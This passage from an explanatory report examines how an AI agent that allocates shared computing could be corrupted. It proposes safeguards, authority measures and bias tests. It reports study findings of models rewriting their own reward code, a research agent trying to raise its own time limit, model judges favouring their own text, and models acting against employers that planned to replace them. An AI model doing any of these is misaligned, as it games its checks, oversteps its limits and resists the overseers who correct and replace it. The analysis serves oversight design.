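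Giving the program less authority reduces what its controller can sell. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru mention Alice, a tool from Brazil's federal comptroller that flags suspicious tenders and leaves the decision to someone else. Its controller could still take a bribe to suppress a flag, like a supervisor who hides evidence for a worker, but could not award the contract in return for one.

### What an AI agent could gain

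An AI agent may also have something like a private benefit. The simplest kind is a payoff named in its instructions. Such payoffs changed how agents behaved in the experiments on paid managers and bribed leaders. A developer can usually find such a payoff by reading the instructions, and then remove it.

Rewards in training are harder to remove. Developers train models partly by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with scoring rules that were easy to cheat. In a small share of later tests, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, without being trained to. Retraining the models not to cheat on the early tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The models are old and the researchers chose tasks that invited cheating, so the result doesn't show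 how often current models do this.

Computing time can benefit an AI agent by helping it finish its work. Lu and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Scientist*, a system that runs its own experiments. When one experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. The extra time would have served its assigned task, but an agent in charge of a shared pool that gave itself more time would be taking it from everyone else.

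An agent that serves one member of a group may favour that member. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. Divided loyalties may explain this result, but so may the fact that a single agent has no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Using one agent for everyone also makes control of that agent more valuable, as it would in Albania.

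Finally, a model may favour its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. An allocator might give more to an agent that runs on the same model because the agent's requests read like the allocator's own writing. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested how models judge text, not how they divide resources.

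Taking away one payoff doesn't remove a goal the model learned elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed models in simulated companies and gave them a reason to act against their employer, such as a plan to replace them. Models from several developers did so, even though nobody had offered to pay them. The scenarios were designed to leave few other options, so they show that this can happen but not that it is common. An agent with such a goal resembles the club member who wants tennis courts, since it gains from the decision itself.

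### Hidden goals and hidden actions

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this to AI teams in which a supervisor agent assigns work to others. The supervisor may not know what goals a worker has (hidden information) or what the worker did (hidden action).

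They give three reasons why a supervisor sees so little. Each worker reads material the supervisor never receives. Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from the numbers that make it up. And a worker's explanation of a decision may differ from the reasoning that produced it.

The usual economic remedy is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues use the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. If the miner works hard, he makes a find worth $2,000 two times out of three, and one worth $500 otherwise. If he shirks, the odds are reversed. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for each large find is just enough to give him one, and it raises the owner's average profit from $1,000 to $1,433.

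The bonus works because the owner knows that the miner wants money. A developer may not know what an AI agent pursues beyond its instructions, so rewarding it with tokens might not affect a goal it learned in training. For hidden goals, Rauba and colleagues recommend screening, which uses tests meant to distinguish an agent that shares the principal's aims from one that only appears to.

An allocator's position is also more awkward than the miner's. It is the principal of the workers it supervises, but an agent of both the operator who runs it and the group whose resources it divides. A contract that makes it loyal to its operator may make it serve the group less well.

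### Who can act alone

Since nobody can be sure of an agent's goals, it helps to know what it could do and whose consent it would need. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, devised a way to measure this. They list possible outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading stored passwords. For each one, they find the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about. A participant can be a person, an agent or an AI reviewer. They then calculate three measures:

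- **System Authority:** the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all
- **Authority Separation:** the number of participants who must act together, averaged over the outcomes that are possible
- **Principal Authority:** one participant's score, averaged over all the outcomes. It gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it plays no necessary part.

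In the village sports club, a payment that needs both the treasurer and a second trustee has a separation of 2, and each of them scores 1/2 for it.

Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI) on 599 outcomes. The table shows some of the results, with the main AI assistant's Principal Authority in the last column.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Authority Separation | Assistant's score |
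|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.84 | 0.34 |
| Gemini, fewest approvals | 552 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Gemini, fewest approvals with AI reviewer | 552 | 1.99 | 0.47 |

Giving Codex full access adds only two outcomes to those the system can produce, but it raises the share of outcomes that Codex can bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

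OpenCode's planning mode stops its main agent from using the ordinary file editor. The agent can still change the same files by running commands or delegating the job, so it can do everything it could in building mode. Gemini's planning mode removes the ability to run commands, and only 76 outcomes remain possible.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design in which separate components propose, authorise and enforce each action. This guarantees that every action is authorised, but only if there is a checkpoint on every route to an action. OpenCode's planning mode doesn't meet that condition. The design is a concept, and Goujon reports no measurements.

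Adding agents doesn't necessarily divide authority. When Codex starts a second assistant, it gets the same score as the first and needs no more approvals, so two agents can now do the same damage. An AI reviewer in Gemini does divide authority, because most actions can't go ahead without it.

These measures count participants but don't account for how independent they are. A reviewer that approves everything counts as much as a careful one, and a reviewer that runs on the same model as the assistant may make the same mistakes. The measures also give every outcome equal weight, however much harm it could do.

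Dividing a job among more agents can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) examined why teams behaved less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference arose because responsibility was spread too thinly, so team members checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting them chat or criticise one another didn't reliably help, but making one agent the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This suggests that a clear duty can improve an agent's decisions without a reward for fulfilling it, though the study compared ways of organising a team rather than ways of rewarding its members.

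### Dividing 100 units of computing

Suppose four firms each own one agent, called A, B, C and D. A fifth agent, the allocator, divides 100 units of computing among them every hour. The firm that owns D also runs the allocator. For each way the allocator could be used for private benefit, the table gives a rule to prevent it, the rule's drawbacks and a test that would show the rule had failed.

| Route of benefit | Rule | Cost | Sign of failure | Basis |
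|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocator uses the computing itself | It has a separate, metered budget, and only the four agents can receive the 100 units | It may lack the computing to study a hard case | Meters show units going elsewhere | Partly tested on AI: Borah capped what a leader could take but didn't ban taking |
| A score in its instructions | Score it only on the group's output | Someone must measure output well | Its score rises while the firms' own results get worse | Tested on AI, with mixed results |
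| Payments from the four agents | Agents can send only a number, with no messages or transfers | It can't learn why a request is urgent | A planted agent gets an offer through and its share rises | Payment bans tested on AI; planted bribes carried over from people |
| Operator's interest in D | Fix D's share in advance, or hire an outside operator | Wasted units, or a fee | The same request gets more under D's name | Carried over from people |
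| Preference for its own model | Remove wording and model names from requests | Useful detail is lost | A request gets more when the allocator's own model writes it | Bias tested on AI judges of text; remedy carried over from anonymous marking |
| A goal learned in training | Cap each share, require a second approval for exceptions, and make replacement easy | Delay, and a reviewer that may be careless | It decides wrongly in secret tests with known answers | Approval structures measured on AI; secret tests carried over from people |
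| Operator changes the instructions | Another firm must agree to any change | That firm can block an urgent repair | The operator makes a change alone during a drill | Carried over from people, such as the two trustees who approve a payment |

The rule for D can harm the group more than the favouritism it prevents. Suppose A, B, C and D have urgent work that needs 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. Each of those units is worth 1 point to the agent that uses it. D can also use extra units for minor jobs, where each unit is worth 0.2 points. The best division gives every agent what it needs for its urgent work and earns the group 100 points.

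If the allocator favours D by 10 units, D's owner gains 2 points, the others lose 10, and the group earns 92. If a rule instead gives D a fixed 25 units, D has 15 more than it urgently needs. D's owner then gains 3 points, the others lose 15, and the group earns only 88. In that hour, the fixed share leaves the group better off only if the allocator would otherwise give D more than 25 units.

Basing D's share on its average use over the past month would waste less, but D's owner could run pointless jobs to raise the average. Impartial rules don't solve this, because the danger is the allocator's decision rather than D's request.

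Even when D's share is fixed, the allocator has another way to help D's owner. If that firm competes with A's owner, the allocator can shift units from A to C, where they are less useful, while D's share still looks proper.

The firms can test for either kind of bias by giving two copies of the allocator the same requests, with two agents' names swapped in one set. If a request gets more under D's name than under B's, the allocator is favouring D. If a request gets less under A's name than under C's, the allocator may be harming a competitor.

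One pair of runs proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose its answers to the same request have a standard deviation of 5 units. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 7. The firms would need about 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting favouritism averaging 2 units at the usual 5% significance level, and about 400 pairs if it averaged 1 unit. Even then, the tests only work if the allocator can't tell them from real requests.

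AuthorityLens can check whether the rules restrict the operator as well as the allocator. Take four outcomes:

- **An ordinary division:** the allocator can approve this alone.
- **More than 50 units for one agent:** the allocator and a reviewer must agree.
- **A change to the instructions:** the operator and another firm must agree.
- **Erasing the log:** nobody can do this.

Three of the four outcomes are possible, so System Authority is 0.75. These three outcomes require an average of 1.67 participants. The allocator scores 0.375 and the operator 0.125.

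If one of the operator's engineers has a password that gives full control of the server, the operator can bring about all four outcomes alone, so its score rises to 1 and Authority Separation falls to 1. The allocator's score is still 0.375, so an audit of the allocator alone would miss the change. An audit of Diella would likewise have to cover AKSHI.

Even a design that passes these tests needs continued checking. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru found that light safeguards reduced corruption in some of their simulated governments but did not reliably prevent severe cases. They recommend testing a system under realistic conditions before giving it real authority. The four firms could do this by having the allocator propose divisions for a month while they keep using their existing method.

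The firms may also compete to run the allocator. If control is worth V to each of them, the contest model predicts that four equal rivals will together spend three-quarters of V to win it. Choosing the operator by lot would prevent this contest but would not reduce favouritism. Closing the routes in the table reduces both, but the operator may then gain nothing from the work, so the firms might have to pay someone to do it.
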